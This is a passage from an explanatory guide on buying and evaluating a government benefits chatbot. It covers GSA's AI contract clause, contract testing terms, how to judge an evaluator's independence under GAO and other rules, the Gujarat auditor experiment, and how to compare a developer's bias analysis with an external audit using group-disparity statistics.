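Both drafts of GSA's proposed clause made the two principles contractual duties and allowed the government to run its own tests. Two law firms compared the drafts, in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026) and *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (Crowell & Moring, 2026).

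| | March draft | June draft |
|---|---|---|
| Contractor's duty under the principles | "Make commercial efforts to ensure" compliance | "Ensure" compliance |
| Government tests | Automated, at any time, with the government's own benchmarks | The same |
| Disclosure of the benchmarks | No duty to disclose | Only if the government cites bias as grounds for action against the contractor |
| Costs of removing the system after termination | Contractor pays reasonable costs, with no cap | Contractor pays only after written notice and a failure to fix the problem, up to a percentage set by the contracting officer |
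| Trade secrets | Government keeps confidential documents confidential | Contractor need not disclose source code, weights or trade secrets |

The testing terms were the most useful part for a buyer. Under the March draft, the contractor had to provide tools for automatically running the government's benchmarks on the system "as deployed and configured for government users". For the benefits agency, that means testing the chatbot with the agency's own rules loaded, a setup the reseller's bias report never covered. GSA also classed the test questions as government data, which contractors may not use to train or improve their models, and this partly solves the problem of the logs.

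GSA made the June draft stricter on bias by replacing "commercial efforts" with "ensure", even as it relaxed other terms. Pullin and her co-authors point out that a contractor could no longer excuse a violation by citing its AI supplier's normal commercial practice.

### What contractors objected to

The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, an association of companies that sell to the government, raised the most detailed objections in its *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026). It argued that no language model can guarantee truthful answers every time, so a contractor who promised to "ensure" truthfulness would be in breach from the first day. It called "neutral, nonpartisan" and "ideological dogmas" subjective terms with no testable criteria, and warned that contracting officers would each enforce them differently.

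The association had a point about truthfulness, but "commercial efforts" is too lax a standard. A reseller could claim to have made such efforts after only reading the developer's model card. Neither draft set a pass mark, which would avoid both problems. If the contract required the chatbot to answer at least 98 of every 100 test questions correctly, the reseller would know what it had promised and the agency could check.

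The association also objected that resellers and integrators would be held responsible for things they cannot see or control. GSA wanted documents on how models make decisions and how developers test for bias, but only the developer has them. A reseller could configure everything correctly and still have to pay for the system's removal because of a fault in the underlying model.

GSA had offered to let contractors show that they had been careful by either passing the clause's requirements on to the companies behind the model or getting a signed attestation that those companies had met them. The association replied that the large developers sell on standard terms and do not sign attestations for individual customers. It proposed that GSA accept published security certificates and FedRAMP approval files instead. These would do little for the benefits agency because, as Hickok notes about FedRAMP,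 a security approval does not detect bias. The association also made a better suggestion, that GSA itself negotiate terms with the main developers and publish a list of those that accept them.

Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia also objected to the principles, the limits on open-source AI or other terms in GSA's AI clause, according to *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026). The software trade group BSA warned that the clause would cut agencies off from leading AI products.

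### The clause now in force

GSA issued the final clause at the end of September as a class deviation, which lets an agency depart from its purchasing regulations before it formally rewrites them. It took effect on 19 October 2026, and a formal rulemaking with public comment is due to follow. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, describes several changes:

- The contractor must now use "reasonable efforts" to design, train and configure the model to answer factual questions accurately and objectively. The phrase "unbiased AI principles" and the ban on embedding partisan judgements have mostly gone.
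- The government keeps its right to run automated tests for bias, truthfulness, safety, "unsolicited ideological content" and anything else it chooses.
- It may suspend use of the model at any time. In June GSA had allowed suspension only until the contractor fixed the problem.
- If the government terminates for cause, the contractor's share of the removal costs cannot exceed 25% of the affected order. On a $2 million chatbot order, that would be $500,000.
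- The contractor has seven days to report a change that materially increases bias, weakens safeguards or makes answers worse.

The change to "reasonable efforts" probably makes a failed test weaker evidence of a breach. Under the June wording, a chatbot that gave false answers would have put the reseller in breach. Now the agency may also have to show that the reseller did not try hard enough, which is difficult when the reseller neither designed nor trained the model. The agency can still switch the chatbot off without proving anything, which is the more urgent remedy for claimants.

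The seven-day rule is also weak in practice, because a reseller that never tests the chatbot after an update may not know that the chatbot's answers have got worse, and so may have nothing to report.

The law firm Wiley Rein reports in *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* that the final clause expressly covers chatbots and overrides conflicting terms of service. Contractors must show compliance partly through attestations from their subcontractors. GSA planned to add the clause on 6 November to the Multiple Award Schedule, its large catalogue of pre-negotiated contracts.

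If the agency buys the chatbot through GSA, it should check that the clause is in its contract. It may still need to add terms on neutrality, because OMB requires contract terms on both principles and GSA has removed most of the neutrality wording. If the agency buys the chatbot another way, it can copy the testing terms into its own contract.

### The government as examiner

If GSA or the benefits agency uses these rights in full, the government runs a test the vendor cannot see, using criteria the government wrote. ISO/IEC would call this second-party evaluation because the government is also the customer. The agency's own staff would also struggle to meet GAO's rule for auditors, because the agency supplied the benefit rules inside the chatbot.

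The test still has some value because the government earns nothing from the sale and will be blamed if the chatbot fails. Keeping the questions secret is good practice for the same reason OMB tells agencies to hide their test data from vendors.

Test questions can stay secret, but vendors should know the criteria for failing. If officials can decide after seeing the answers what counts as "unsolicited ideological content", they can fail a vendor they dislike or pass one they favour, and nobody outside could tell. Hickok's account of Grok is about leniency, as she accuses the government of ignoring evidence against the vendor.

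The June draft would have helped only with the first problem, by requiring GSA to explain a finding of bias to a contractor it was acting against. If the chatbot passed because the test was too easy, nobody would have had to disclose anything, and claimants would have had no way to find out.

The government's test is a sensible check for a customer to make, and the agency should run it but not describe the result to the public as independent. The agency could make the result more credible by setting the criteria and pass mark beforehand, publishing them, and letting its inspector general or an outside laboratory examine the questions and answers afterwards.

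### What to put in the chatbot contract

The agency needs more than the standard terms. It should negotiate these before it picks a winner, while the reseller still has competitors:

1. Define the thing under test as the chatbot that claimants will use, with the agency's rules and the reseller's instructions loaded, and record the model version.
2. Give the agency the right to test before launch, every quarter and after each significant change. The reseller provides an automated way to submit questions and does not charge for test use.
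3. Treat test questions and answers as government data. Neither the reseller nor the developer may use them to train, adjust or evaluate anything.
4. Set pass marks in numbers, including the largest acceptable gap between English and Spanish. The agency has to choose these figures itself, because they are decisions about how many claimants may get a wrong answer.
5. If the reseller runs a test, require every question, answer, setting and scoring rule, and let the agency repeat a sample. Leave out "if practicable".
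6. Require all eight items from OMB's list, including the developer's bias tests and the methods behind them. Don't ask for model weights.
7. Require notice before the model changes, with time to try the new version while the old one still runs. In its March draft GSA asked contractors to make reasonable efforts to allow 30 days for a major version and 15 for a minor one. Zava (2026), in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*, advises private buyers to copy the final clause's combination of notice, access to the new model and tests by the buyer. The agency should also be able to return to the old version if the new one fails.
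8. Mark the accuracy, testing and notice terms as material to payment. Give the reseller a fixed period, perhaps 30 days, to correct a failure, and let the agency suspend the chatbot in the meantime.
9. Send complaints about wrong answers to the agency as well as to the reseller.
10. Allow the agency to show the results to its inspector general and to an outside evaluator, and to publish a summary. OMB protects only internal sharing.

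The reseller may say it cannot promise some of this because the developer will not agree. The agency should then ask the developer to sign a short side agreement covering model changes, test data and bias documents. If the developer refuses, the agency can consider a rival bid built on another company's model, or limit the chatbot to general questions and send anyone who asks about their own eligibility to a caseworker.

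## Deciding whether an evaluator is independent

If the benefits agency advertises for someone to examine its chatbot, every firm that replies will call itself independent, so the agency needs a way to check. The most useful method is in the Yellow Book, GAO's manual for auditors, which lists seven threats to an auditor's independence and explains how to deal with them. GAO (2024) overhauled the chapter on quality management in the current edition but listed no changes to the independence rules.

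### How to run the check

GAO wrote the procedure for auditors who are examining their own position. A buyer can follow much the same steps:

1. Work out who is responsible for what the evaluator will examine. The developer answers for the model, the reseller for its instructions to the model, and the agency for the benefit rules.
2. Ask the evaluator to disclose in writing its income from each of them, any shares, earlier work on the system, job talks, family ties, and anyone's right to change its report.
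3. Compare the answers with the seven threats.
4. Decide how serious each threat is, and then how serious they are together, because GAO warns that threats can have a cumulative effect.
5. Find a safeguard for every serious threat and record it.
6. Reject the evaluator if a serious threat remains.
7. Check again whenever the facts change, for instance when a new tester joins the team.

A threat is serious if it would stop a "reasonable and informed third party" from concluding that the evaluator is independent. GAO uses this phrase for a hypothetical person who has the skill to judge the auditor's work and knows all the relevant facts, including the safeguards. This test is stricter than asking whether the evaluator feels unbiased, but more lenient than asking whether a hostile journalist could criticize the connection.

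GAO requires auditors to be independent for the whole period the audit covers, as well as while they are working on it. If the evaluator will report on the chatbot's answers since January, ending a February conflict in June generally doesn't make it independent. If auditors discover a threat to their independence after publishing, and would have written a different report had they known, they must warn the report's known users, take it off their website and post a notice saying it was removed. The agency can require the same of the evaluator in its contract.

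### The seven threats

| Threat | How it might arise with the chatbot | Safeguard | When to turn the evaluator down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-interest | A tester is discussing a job with the developer, or the firm earns much of its income there | Take the tester off the team; have another firm repeat part of the work | The firm could not afford to lose the developer's business |
| Self-review | The firm trained the reseller's staff to write the chatbot's instructions | Another firm evaluates that part | The firm designed the chatbot or made significant changes to its code |
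| Bias | The lead tester has campaigned against chatbots in benefits offices | Someone with different views scores the same answers separately | One person with strong preconceptions sets the criteria and does all the scoring |
| Familiarity | A tester's sister manages the reseller's sales team | Replace the tester | The sister's relative owns the testing firm |
| Undue influence | The reseller picks the questions, allows only two days, or threatens to hire someone else | The contract gives the evaluator control of questions, timing and wording | The reseller can still overrule the findings |
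| Management participation | The evaluator offers to decide which faults the reseller should fix | The evaluator recommends and the reseller decides | The evaluator has already made such decisions |
| Structural | The agency's testing office reports to the head of claimant services | The office reports to the head of the agency | The head of claimant services can still limit the tests or block the report |

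Only some entries in the last column are absolute limits set by GAO. Auditors who take on management's responsibilities lose their independence, and no safeguard can restore it. They also lose it if they design a computer system that plays a significant role in the operations under audit, or make more than insignificant changes to its source code. Most of the other entries are judgements under GAO's general rule that auditors aren't independent if they can't reduce a threat to their independence to an acceptable level.

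GAO also absolutely prohibits auditors from providing ongoing monitoring of an organisation's internal controls and then auditing that organisation, which could affect many AI testing firms. For example, if a company sells the reseller weekly checks of the chatbot's accuracy, and the reseller relies on them to decide when to step in, that company shouldn't audit the chatbot. A single earlier evaluation is a smaller threat to independence, and safeguards may be enough.

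A large consultancy with a conflict of interest may offer staff from a different office. This does little to resolve the conflict, because GAO treats offices and affiliates under common control as one organisation. Keeping the people who did the earlier work off the evaluation team can help when the conflict is milder, but not when the firm built the system.

Repeating part of a chatbot evaluation is a cheap safeguard. A second firm could put 60 of the 300 test questions to the same version of the chatbot in a day, which would expose invented or badly scored results. Repeating them would not show that the questions were too easy, so the second firm should also read all 300.

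GAO accepts an agency's internal auditors as independent for reports within the organisation if the head of the audit office meets five conditions. The head must answer to the agency's head or deputy head, report results both to that official and to those charged with governance, sit outside the unit under audit, have access to those charged with governance, and be free enough from pressure that they can report without fear of reprisal. GAO also counts such an office as an external auditor when it audits contractors, provided nothing else impairs its independence. The agency's audit office could therefore examine the reseller's work as an external auditor, but it would still be an internal auditor when it examined the benefit rules.

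### Independence rules in other fields

The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) has its own list of seven threats to independence, five of which match GAO's. Instead of bias and structural threats, it lists adverse interest, such as a lawsuit between accountant and client, and advocacy, where the accountant promotes the client's cause. Advocacy is worth adding to the agency's check, since an evaluator who appears in a developer's advertising has a position to defend. The AICPA also treats an audit team member who directly owns any stock in the client as not independent.

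ISO/IEC 17020 is an international standard for inspection bodies, which check whether things such as vehicles and industrial equipment meet requirements. According to CITA's *New ISO 17020 Standard Introduced* (2026), inspection now explicitly combines measurement with professional judgement, a description that fits chatbot testing fairly well. The 2012 edition sorts inspection bodies into three types, according to a summary by the software company Cenosco. Type A is a third party. Type B is a separate part of an organisation that inspects for its parent. Type C is also part of an organisation, but has safeguards that keep inspection apart from the organisation's other activities.

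The edition of ISO/IEC 17020 published on 27 March 2026 has only Type A and Type non-A, according to European Accreditation's *Publication of the new international standards*. Inspection bodies have three years to move to it, according to UKAS's *ISO/IEC 17020 Transition*, so buyers will see both old and new labels for some time. All inspection bodies must be impartial, whatever their type. The same body can be Type A for some activities and non-A for others, according to NATA's *ISO/IEC 17020:2026 Gap Analysis* (2026), so a laboratory's general claim to be Type A doesn't establish that it is Type A for a particular job. European Accreditation leaves it to whoever runs a certification scheme to specify the type, and an agency writing its own tender should also specify it.

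The European Union has firmer limits for very large online platforms and search engines. Article 37 of its Digital Services Act requires each of them to have an outside organisation audit it every year. The conditions for the auditor's independence cover other services, the length of the relationship and fees. Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment* gives their wording.

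| | GAO | AICPA | ISO/IEC 17020 | EU Article 37 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other paid work | Some kinds always disqualify; auditors assess the rest as threats | Much the same | In the 2012 edition, a Type A body may not design, supply or use the items it inspects | None on the audited matters for 12 months before and 12 months after |
| Length of relationship | No fixed limit, but long association is a threat | No fixed limit, but long association is a threat | The body must keep watching its relationships for threats | At most 10 consecutive years |
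| Fee that depends on the result | Would count as a self-interest threat | Banned for clients whose accounts the firm audits | Inspectors' pay must not influence results | Banned |

The European limits are easy to check against invoices and dates, but they are crude. Under the 12-month rule alone, a consultancy that built the chatbot could audit it a year after finishing the job. An agency using GAO's approach would catch that, but would have to use more judgement. The best course is to use fixed limits to reject the obvious cases quickly, then assess the rest against GAO's threats to independence.

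Another weakness of Article 37 is that the company with the most to lose from a tough audit decides whether the auditor is suitable. EU Reporter notes that each platform must verify its own auditor's capabilities and independence. These audits are now routine. Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act* reports that the second round came out in late 2025 for all but two of the designated services.

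All four sets of rules generally let an audited company choose and pay its own evaluator. There is good evidence that this matters more than most of the things the rules restrict.

### What happened when Gujarat changed who chose the auditors

The best evidence comes from pollution control in the Indian state of Gujarat, where Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran a two-year experiment with the environmental regulator (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

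Since 1996, Gujarat's High Court had required plants likely to pollute heavily to hire an outside auditor every year. The auditor visited three times a year, measured pollutants in the plant's air and water, and sent a report to the plant and the regulator. On paper, the scheme had several safeguards. Audit teams needed relevant degrees and had to renew their certification every two years. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, a much tighter limit than the EU's ten years. An auditor caught filing inaccurate reports could lose its certification.

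Yet the regulator, the auditors and the plants all told the researchers that the reports were unreliable. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, roughly $480 at the time, when a proper one at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. At that price, some auditors were presumably not taking all the measurements.

The researchers took all 473 eligible plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat and assigned them at random, 233 to a reformed system and 240 to the existing one. The reform had four parts:

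- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- Auditors received a flat 45,000 rupees per plant from a central pool, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely the auditors' readings matched those repeat measurements. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

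To find out how honest the old system was, the researchers also had the colleges repeat measurements at some plants outside the reform. About 29% of the auditors' readings there falsely showed a pollutant within the legal limit. For soot and dust from boilers, auditors reported 7% of plants over the limit, while the colleges found 59%. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' soot and dust readings fell just below the limit, low enough to show compliance without raising suspicion.

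Under the reform, false reports of compliance fell by about 80%, from roughly 29% of readings to 6%. Duflo and colleagues found that some audit firms working under both systems at the same time reported compliance less often at the plants in the reform, where someone else chose, paid and checked the auditors. The improvement is therefore hard to attribute to better auditors.

About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the reform than at the others. Nearly all of the reduction was in water pollution and at the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could easily have been chance.

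The regulator's penalties probably explain this pattern. The regulator threatened to close plants or cut off their electricity in more than 70% of cases where pollution exceeded ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where a plant was slightly over. Honest reports were therefore likely to bring severe penalties for the worst polluters but not for most others. If an agency commissions an honest test of its chatbot and then does nothing about the results, it should likewise expect the reseller to change little.

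### What the experiment cannot settle

Duflo and colleagues introduced random assignment, central payment, higher fees and repeat measurements together, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. They thought the parts depended on one another, because an auditor could take a higher fee and still invent the readings if nobody checked them, and would still gain from a reputation for leniency without random assignment. There is some separate evidence on accuracy bonuses, because the pollution levels in auditors' reports jumped when the bonuses began in the second year. However, the researchers did not randomise the timing, so something else that changed that season could explain the jump.

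An agency that copies only one part of the package therefore can't count on the 80%. If it pays the evaluator itself but never checks the work, the evaluator has one less reason to please the reseller but can still do a sloppy job.

Some features of the Gujarat audits may not apply to AI. The auditors measured physical quantities against a legal limit, and a second reading with the same equipment could settle most doubts. There is no legal limit for bias in a chatbot unless the agency sets one, and two honest evaluators may disagree about whether an answer is misleading. In one study of food safety, inspectors who saw the same conditions disagreed on how to apply the health code 60% of the time. The comparison is most useful for questions with a definite answer, such as whether the chatbot stated the income limit correctly.

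Gujarat also had a few dozen audit firms, more of which wanted to join than the researchers needed, and each visit took about a day. An AI evaluator may need weeks to understand one system. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where auditors must first learn a client's business. Their study covered only two years, which may have been too short for the plants to begin colluding with the people repeating the measurements.

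About three in ten plants filed no audit in a typical year, with or without the reform, and the researchers found signs that especially dirty plants avoided audits under the old system. This problem would certainly carry over to voluntary AI audits, because the vendors with the most to hide could choose not to have one.

### Credit ratings and company accounts

Credit rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay, and the borrower usually pays for the rating. Strobl and Xia (2011), as summarised by Duflo and colleagues, compared ratings of the same companies from two agencies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The gap between the two ratings was wider where the first agency plausibly had more business at stake. Because both agencies rated the same companies, differences between borrowers can't explain the gap, and a difference in the agencies' methods would not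 obviously grow with the money involved. The study was not an experiment, though, and companies that buy a lot of services may differ from others in ways the researchers could not see.

The hope of future work can be enough to influence an evaluator. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022), a review of how audits work in other fields, cites research by Causholli and others that found lower-quality audits of company accounts where clients were willing to buy other services from the auditor later. The agency should therefore ask what an evaluator hopes to sell the developer, as well as what it has already sold. However, another study in the review found that the chance to sell other services did not affect the quality of independent experts' reports on company takeovers.

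Changing evaluators regularly has more mixed results. In nearly 17,000 audits of suppliers, inspectors were more lenient towards companies they had inspected before. But an auditor who stays longer learns more about the client, and studies of rotation in financial audit found only modest benefits. For the chatbot, the agency could keep the same firm for several rounds of testing and change the lead tester, or have a newcomer repeat a sample of the tests in each round.

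### Proposals for AI audits

Raji and colleagues apply these lessons to AI. They argue that if a company chooses and pays its auditor, sets the scope and access, and faces few consequences, the audit "may be functionally indistinguishable from first-party audit". Their examples come from hiring software. HireVue, which sells automated job interviews, hired the consultancy ORCAA to audit it. ORCAA reviewed the documentation for only one of HireVue's assessments and did not independently test the data or models. HireVue also made people sign a confidentiality agreement before they could read the results. Pymetrics, another vendor, had a "cooperative audit" in which it helped frame the auditors' questions.

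They propose several changes:

- A regulator or accreditation body would choose the auditor, or a central fund would pay, so that the audited company has less of a hold over the result.
- An oversight board, modelled on the PCAOB, would set standards, discipline auditors, and decide whether to require rotation and ban the sale of other services.
- Auditors would need training and accreditation, and the pool would include public interest groups, law firms and journalists as well as academics.
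- Audit reports would go into a register, with summaries available to the public or to people with a good reason to see them.

The case for the board is fairly strong. Raji and colleagues cite a study that found PCAOB inspections raised the quality of financial audits by driving out weaker auditors. They prefer accreditation to government licensing, partly because licensing tends to reduce the supply of a service and has shown mixed effects on its quality.

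Accreditation alone would not ensure honest evaluations. The auditors in Gujarat all had certificates from the regulator, and many filed false reports anyway. A certificate can show that an evaluator knows how to do the work, but the evaluator also needs a reason to report the results honestly.

Central payment is backed by the best experiment but has almost no record of routine use. Raji and colleagues compared ten third-party audit schemes, mostly American federal ones, in areas ranging from organic food to nursing homes. Six used private auditors, and in all six the audited company chose and paid them. In the other four, public officials did the inspecting. None used private auditors chosen and paid by an outside body, which is the arrangement Duflo and colleagues tested. In every market Duflo and colleagues knew of, the audited party hired its auditor directly. Resistance from companies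 may explain why central payment is so rare, but a central fund for AI audits would still have little precedent.

### Too few evaluators

The most serious objection to these proposals is that few people can test language models well, and many of them need developers for both access and income. Random assignment worked in Gujarat with 34 to 42 audit firms. If only three laboratories could test the chatbot properly, the reseller would have a one-in-three chance of drawing its favourite, and each laboratory would expect to be assigned the same developer again soon. Strict rules about past income could disqualify every evaluator, or leave only firms that no developer has thought worth hiring.

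A central fund also doesn't solve the problem of access. A developer that can't withhold the evaluator's fee may still withhold information, delay replies or close the evaluator's account. Raji and colleagues describe Facebook sending a cease-and-desist letter to New York University researchers who were studying its advertising system. Access is even harder to get for evaluators of the most advanced models, because they may need kinds of access that ordinary customers don't have.

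The shortage of experts is a good reason to phase in strict rules, but a weak reason to let vendors choose their evaluators, because scarcity doesn't make an expert who depends on the vendor more credible. Vendor choice may also contribute to the shortage, since people have less reason to train as independent evaluators if vendors prefer to hire lenient ones. An agency can require access for evaluators in its contract with the vendor. A developer can let evaluators run tests through a controlled connection without handing over the model, much as NIST does when it tests face recognition software.

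Agencies could also share evaluators. If ten of them paid into a fund that assigned laboratories to test their chatbots, no single vendor or programme manager would control which laboratory got the next job. This would require a common test method and someone to run the fund, but Congress would not have to create a national oversight board first.

### Three candidates for the chatbot

Suppose three organisations apply to evaluate the benefits chatbot, and each answers the agency's questions about money, people and earlier work.

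**The consultancy that helped build the chatbot** spent four months writing the reseller's instructions to the model and organising the benefit rules. It knows the chatbot better than anyone else and offers to evaluate it with a team from another city.

The agency should turn the firm down because it would be judging its own design. Reporting a serious fault would mean admitting a mistake in its own work, which GAO also counts as a self-interest threat. Sending staff from another city would not solve this, nor would waiting a year while claimants were still using the firm's design.

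GAO would be more lenient if the earlier work were unrelated to the subject of the audit. If the consultancy had only set up the reseller's payroll, it might qualify for a performance audit of the chatbot. As things stand, it can still help by giving the evaluator its records and answering questions.

A university group that has published good research on errors in Spanish-language answers offers to work for the agency without charge. The developer pays for two of the group's eight researchers and gives the group free use of its models.

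This case is harder. The reseller has no leverage over the group, and the developer did not ask for the test. But the developer is responsible for the model, and the group could lose a quarter of its staff after a damaging report. Article 37 might not apply, because a research grant is not obviously a service and no fee formally depends on the result, though the group may expect the grant's renewal to depend on it.

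The agency needs to know more before it decides:

1. When does the grant come up for renewal, and can the developer cancel it early?
2. Can the developer read or delay the group's papers before publication?
3. Are any of the researchers applying for jobs or internships there?
4. Could the group keep testing if the developer withdrew free access?

If the grant has two years left, the developer has no say over publications, and the funded researchers stay off the project, the agency could reasonably use the group for part of the work. The group might score the Spanish answers while another evaluator rescores a sample of them. The agency should pay for the group's access to the chatbot so the developer can't cut it off. If the grant is due for renewal next month, the group should not do the evaluation, however honest its members are. GAO sets no percentage of income at which dependence becomes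 excessive, so the agency will have to explain its choice in writing.

The agency pays a laboratory that has never worked for the reseller or the developer. The laboratory quotes a fixed fee and shows its accreditation certificate.

An accredited evaluator is the strongest candidate, but the agency should read the accreditation certificate before relying on it. A laboratory accredited to test medical devices may know nothing about language models, and an assessor accredited for a federal security programme may not recognise a wrong answer on survivors' benefits. Even an expert body with nothing to sell can overlook something important. Raji and colleagues point out that NIST tested face recognition software for years but measured differences between demographic groups only after outside researchers had drawn attention to the problem.

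The price is also worth checking. If the laboratory asks 300 questions five times each and a specialist spends three minutes on each answer, scoring alone will take 75 hours. A quote that covers only ten hours means somebody plans to skip most of the scoring, as the cheap audits in Gujarat suggested.

The agency also has influence over the evaluation. It chose and pays the laboratory, and it supplied the chatbot's benefit rules. The head of claimant services still wants a launch by spring. If he manages the contract, the laboratory may worry more about displeasing him than about displeasing the reseller. The agency's inspector general or audit office could instead choose the laboratory and approve payment, under a contract that forbids anyone to end the work because of its findings.

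Even a single agency can copy much of the Gujarat reform. It can choose the laboratory by lot if two or three are qualified, pay a fixed fee that covers the work, and have someone else repeat 20% of the questions without telling the laboratory which ones. It can also promise the laboratory a bonus if the repeat results match. The agency should agree beforehand on how to treat answers that vary from one attempt to the next, or it may punish an honest laboratory for the chatbot's inconsistency.

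## A developer's bias analysis compared with an external audit

The laboratory that the agency hires can start from the bias report in the reseller's bid, though most of the figures in that report come from the developer. The developer had better access than the laboratory will get, but it also chose what to measure and publish, so the laboratory must decide how much of the analysis to rely on.

### How a developer audits itself

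The internal method goes back to a framework in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020). Most of its authors worked at Google. They borrowed from aviation, medical devices and finance, and wanted a team of employees to examine an AI product before its launch, in five stages:

1. **Scoping.** The auditors establish what the product is for and whom it might harm. They write an ethical review and a social impact assessment.
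2. **Mapping.** They find out who built each part, interview the engineers and start a list of possible failures.
3. **Artifact collection.** They gather the documents that the engineers should have produced, such as a datasheet on the training data and a model card on performance. Sometimes they can make the engineers write whatever is missing.
4. **Testing.** They try to provoke the failures on their list, and rate each risk by its likelihood and severity.
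5. **Reflection.** They compare the results with the company's stated principles, agree on repairs with the engineers, and write a summary report backed by a file of the key decisions.

One of their imaginary examples is a photo booth that takes a picture when the customer smiles. An outsider testing the finished booth might notice that it often missed older people's smiles. The internal team can look for the cause in the datasheet, which shows that nearly 78% of the people in the training pictures are 45 or younger, and can add older faces before anyone uses the booth. In a second example, a tool for screening reports of child abuse, the audit might lead the company to cancel the project.

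Outside auditors at the time could seldom do any of this. Raji and colleagues pointed out that these auditors usually arrived after launch, when the system had already affected people, and could only send it inputs and study the outputs. Companies treated training data as a trade secret. A developer can also repeat tests more cheaply, rerunning thousands of questions after every change to a model, while a customer would have to pay for another audit.

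The 2020 framework does not say how close to equal a system's performance must be across groups if auditors find that it works less well for one than another. Raji and colleagues hoped that the field would develop tolerances like those in safety engineering. They also conceded that internal auditors share an interest with the people they audit, and that internal audits can turn into reputation management. In the industries whose audit practices they drew on, internal audit is only one of several checks.

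### What developers do now

Developers have since automated much of the testing stage. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) introduced an automated version of a test that had previously needed a lot of manual work. OpenAI built its own political test the same autumn. A language model grades the answers in both tests, so the developer can run the whole test on every new release. The results often appear in the model's system card.

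The tests keep changing, though, which makes it harder to follow a developer's scores over time. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns against comparing its results directly with those in earlier cards, because policies, graders and test questions have changed. OpenAI also corrected the card's scores on a health test less than three weeks after publication because it had set the test up wrongly. The correction is to the company's credit, but a reseller who had copied the original scores into a bid would be quoting wrong numbers.

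A published score mostly reflects the testing stage. A buyer learns little from it about the interviews, the training data or the arguments over whether to launch. These take up most of the 2020 framework and are the parts an outsider would find hardest to reproduce.

### How an external auditor works

An external audit of the benefits chatbot would go roughly like this:

1. The agency states the question, the criteria and the pass marks.
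2. The auditor records exactly which system is under test and arranges for nobody to change it during the work.
3. The auditor collects the documents and writes test questions that neither company has seen.
4. The auditor runs each question several times and scores the answers under rules that it settled beforehand.
5. The reseller and developer may point out factual mistakes in the draft, but they can't rewrite the findings.
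6. The auditor reports a conclusion on each criterion, and says where the evidence was too thin to reach one.

The two procedures may include identical tests. They differ in who makes the decisions:

| Decision | Developer's bias analysis | External audit |
|---|---|---|
| Question | The developer asks about its model in general | The client asks about the system it will use |
| Metric | The developer chooses, perhaps after seeing some results | The client or auditor chooses before testing |
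| Data | The developer has the training data, real conversations and its own test questions | The auditor writes its own questions and sees the rest only if the developer agrees |
| Threshold | The developer sets one, or leaves it out | The criteria include one |
| Version | The developer can test unreleased versions and retest after each change | The auditor tests the version in use |
| Unfavourable results | The developer's staff see them first, and maybe nobody else does | The auditor sees them and must tell the client |
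| Publication | The developer decides | The contract or the law decides |

The last two rows of the table do the most damage to a developer's credibility. A developer that measures the gap between two groups in ten ways, and finds that nine look fine, can publish any of the nine and leave out the tenth without reporting a false number. Readers of a bias report usually cannot tell whether the developer has done this. There is no sign that Anthropic did so with its political test, and it published a comparison in which two competitors scored slightly higher than its own models.

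An external audit loses its advantage if the vendor keeps these decisions, as Pymetrics partly did when it helped to frame its auditors' questions.

### Measuring gaps between groups

The simplest measure of a group disparity is the *impact ratio*, the rate at which one group gets a good outcome divided by the rate for the group that does best. Suppose that during a pilot the chatbot encourages 30 of 100 English-speaking claimants to apply for a benefit, and 22 of 100 Spanish-speaking claimants. The impact ratio for Spanish speakers is 0.22 divided by 0.30, or about 0.73.

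The chatbot fails a common rule of thumb that treats any ratio below four-fifths (0.8) as a warning sign. The rule comes from hiring guidelines that federal agencies adopted in 1978, so it has no special authority over chatbots.

With only 100 people in each group, however, chance could easily have produced the gap. Statisticians usually calculate the margin of error on the logarithm of the ratio, which here has a standard error of the square root of (1/22 − 1/100 + 1/30 − 1/100), or about 0.24. Going 1.96 standard errors either side of the logarithm of 0.73 and converting back gives a 95% interval of about 0.46 to 1.18. The pilot is compatible with a chatbot that encourages Spanish speakers less than half as often as English speakers, or one that slightly favours them. Even with 1,000 people in each group and the same rates, the interval would run from 0.63 to 0.85. That would be good evidence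 of some gap, but the true ratio could still be above or below 0.8.

Using a different metric on the same 200 conversations can also reverse the result. The chatbot failed to encourage 70 English speakers and 78 Spanish speakers. If the analyst compares those figures instead, the ratio is 0.90 (70 to 78), and the chatbot passes.

So can the choice of groups. If the chatbot also encouraged 30 of 100 Mandarin speakers, an analyst could merge them with the Spanish speakers into a group of people who don't use English. That group's rate is 52 in 200, or 26%, which gives a ratio of 0.87. Splitting the conversations by type of benefit might change the picture again:

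| Questions about | English speakers encouraged | Spanish speakers encouraged |
|---|---|---|
| Retirement benefits | 28 of 80 (35%) | 16 of 40 (40%) |
| Survivors' benefits | 2 of 20 (10%) | 6 of 60 (10%) |
| Both | 30 of 100 (30%) | 22 of 100 (22%) |

Spanish speakers now do at least as well as English speakers on each benefit. Their overall rate is lower because a larger share of them ask about survivors' benefits, where the chatbot seldom encourages anyone. A vendor that stops its analysis there could miss a real problem. If the chatbot is wrongly discouraging widows in both languages, the mistake harms Spanish speakers more, and the overall ratio correctly indicated a disparity. Ratios of outcomes can't show whether the chatbot's answers are wrong, so somebody has to compare them with the benefit rules.

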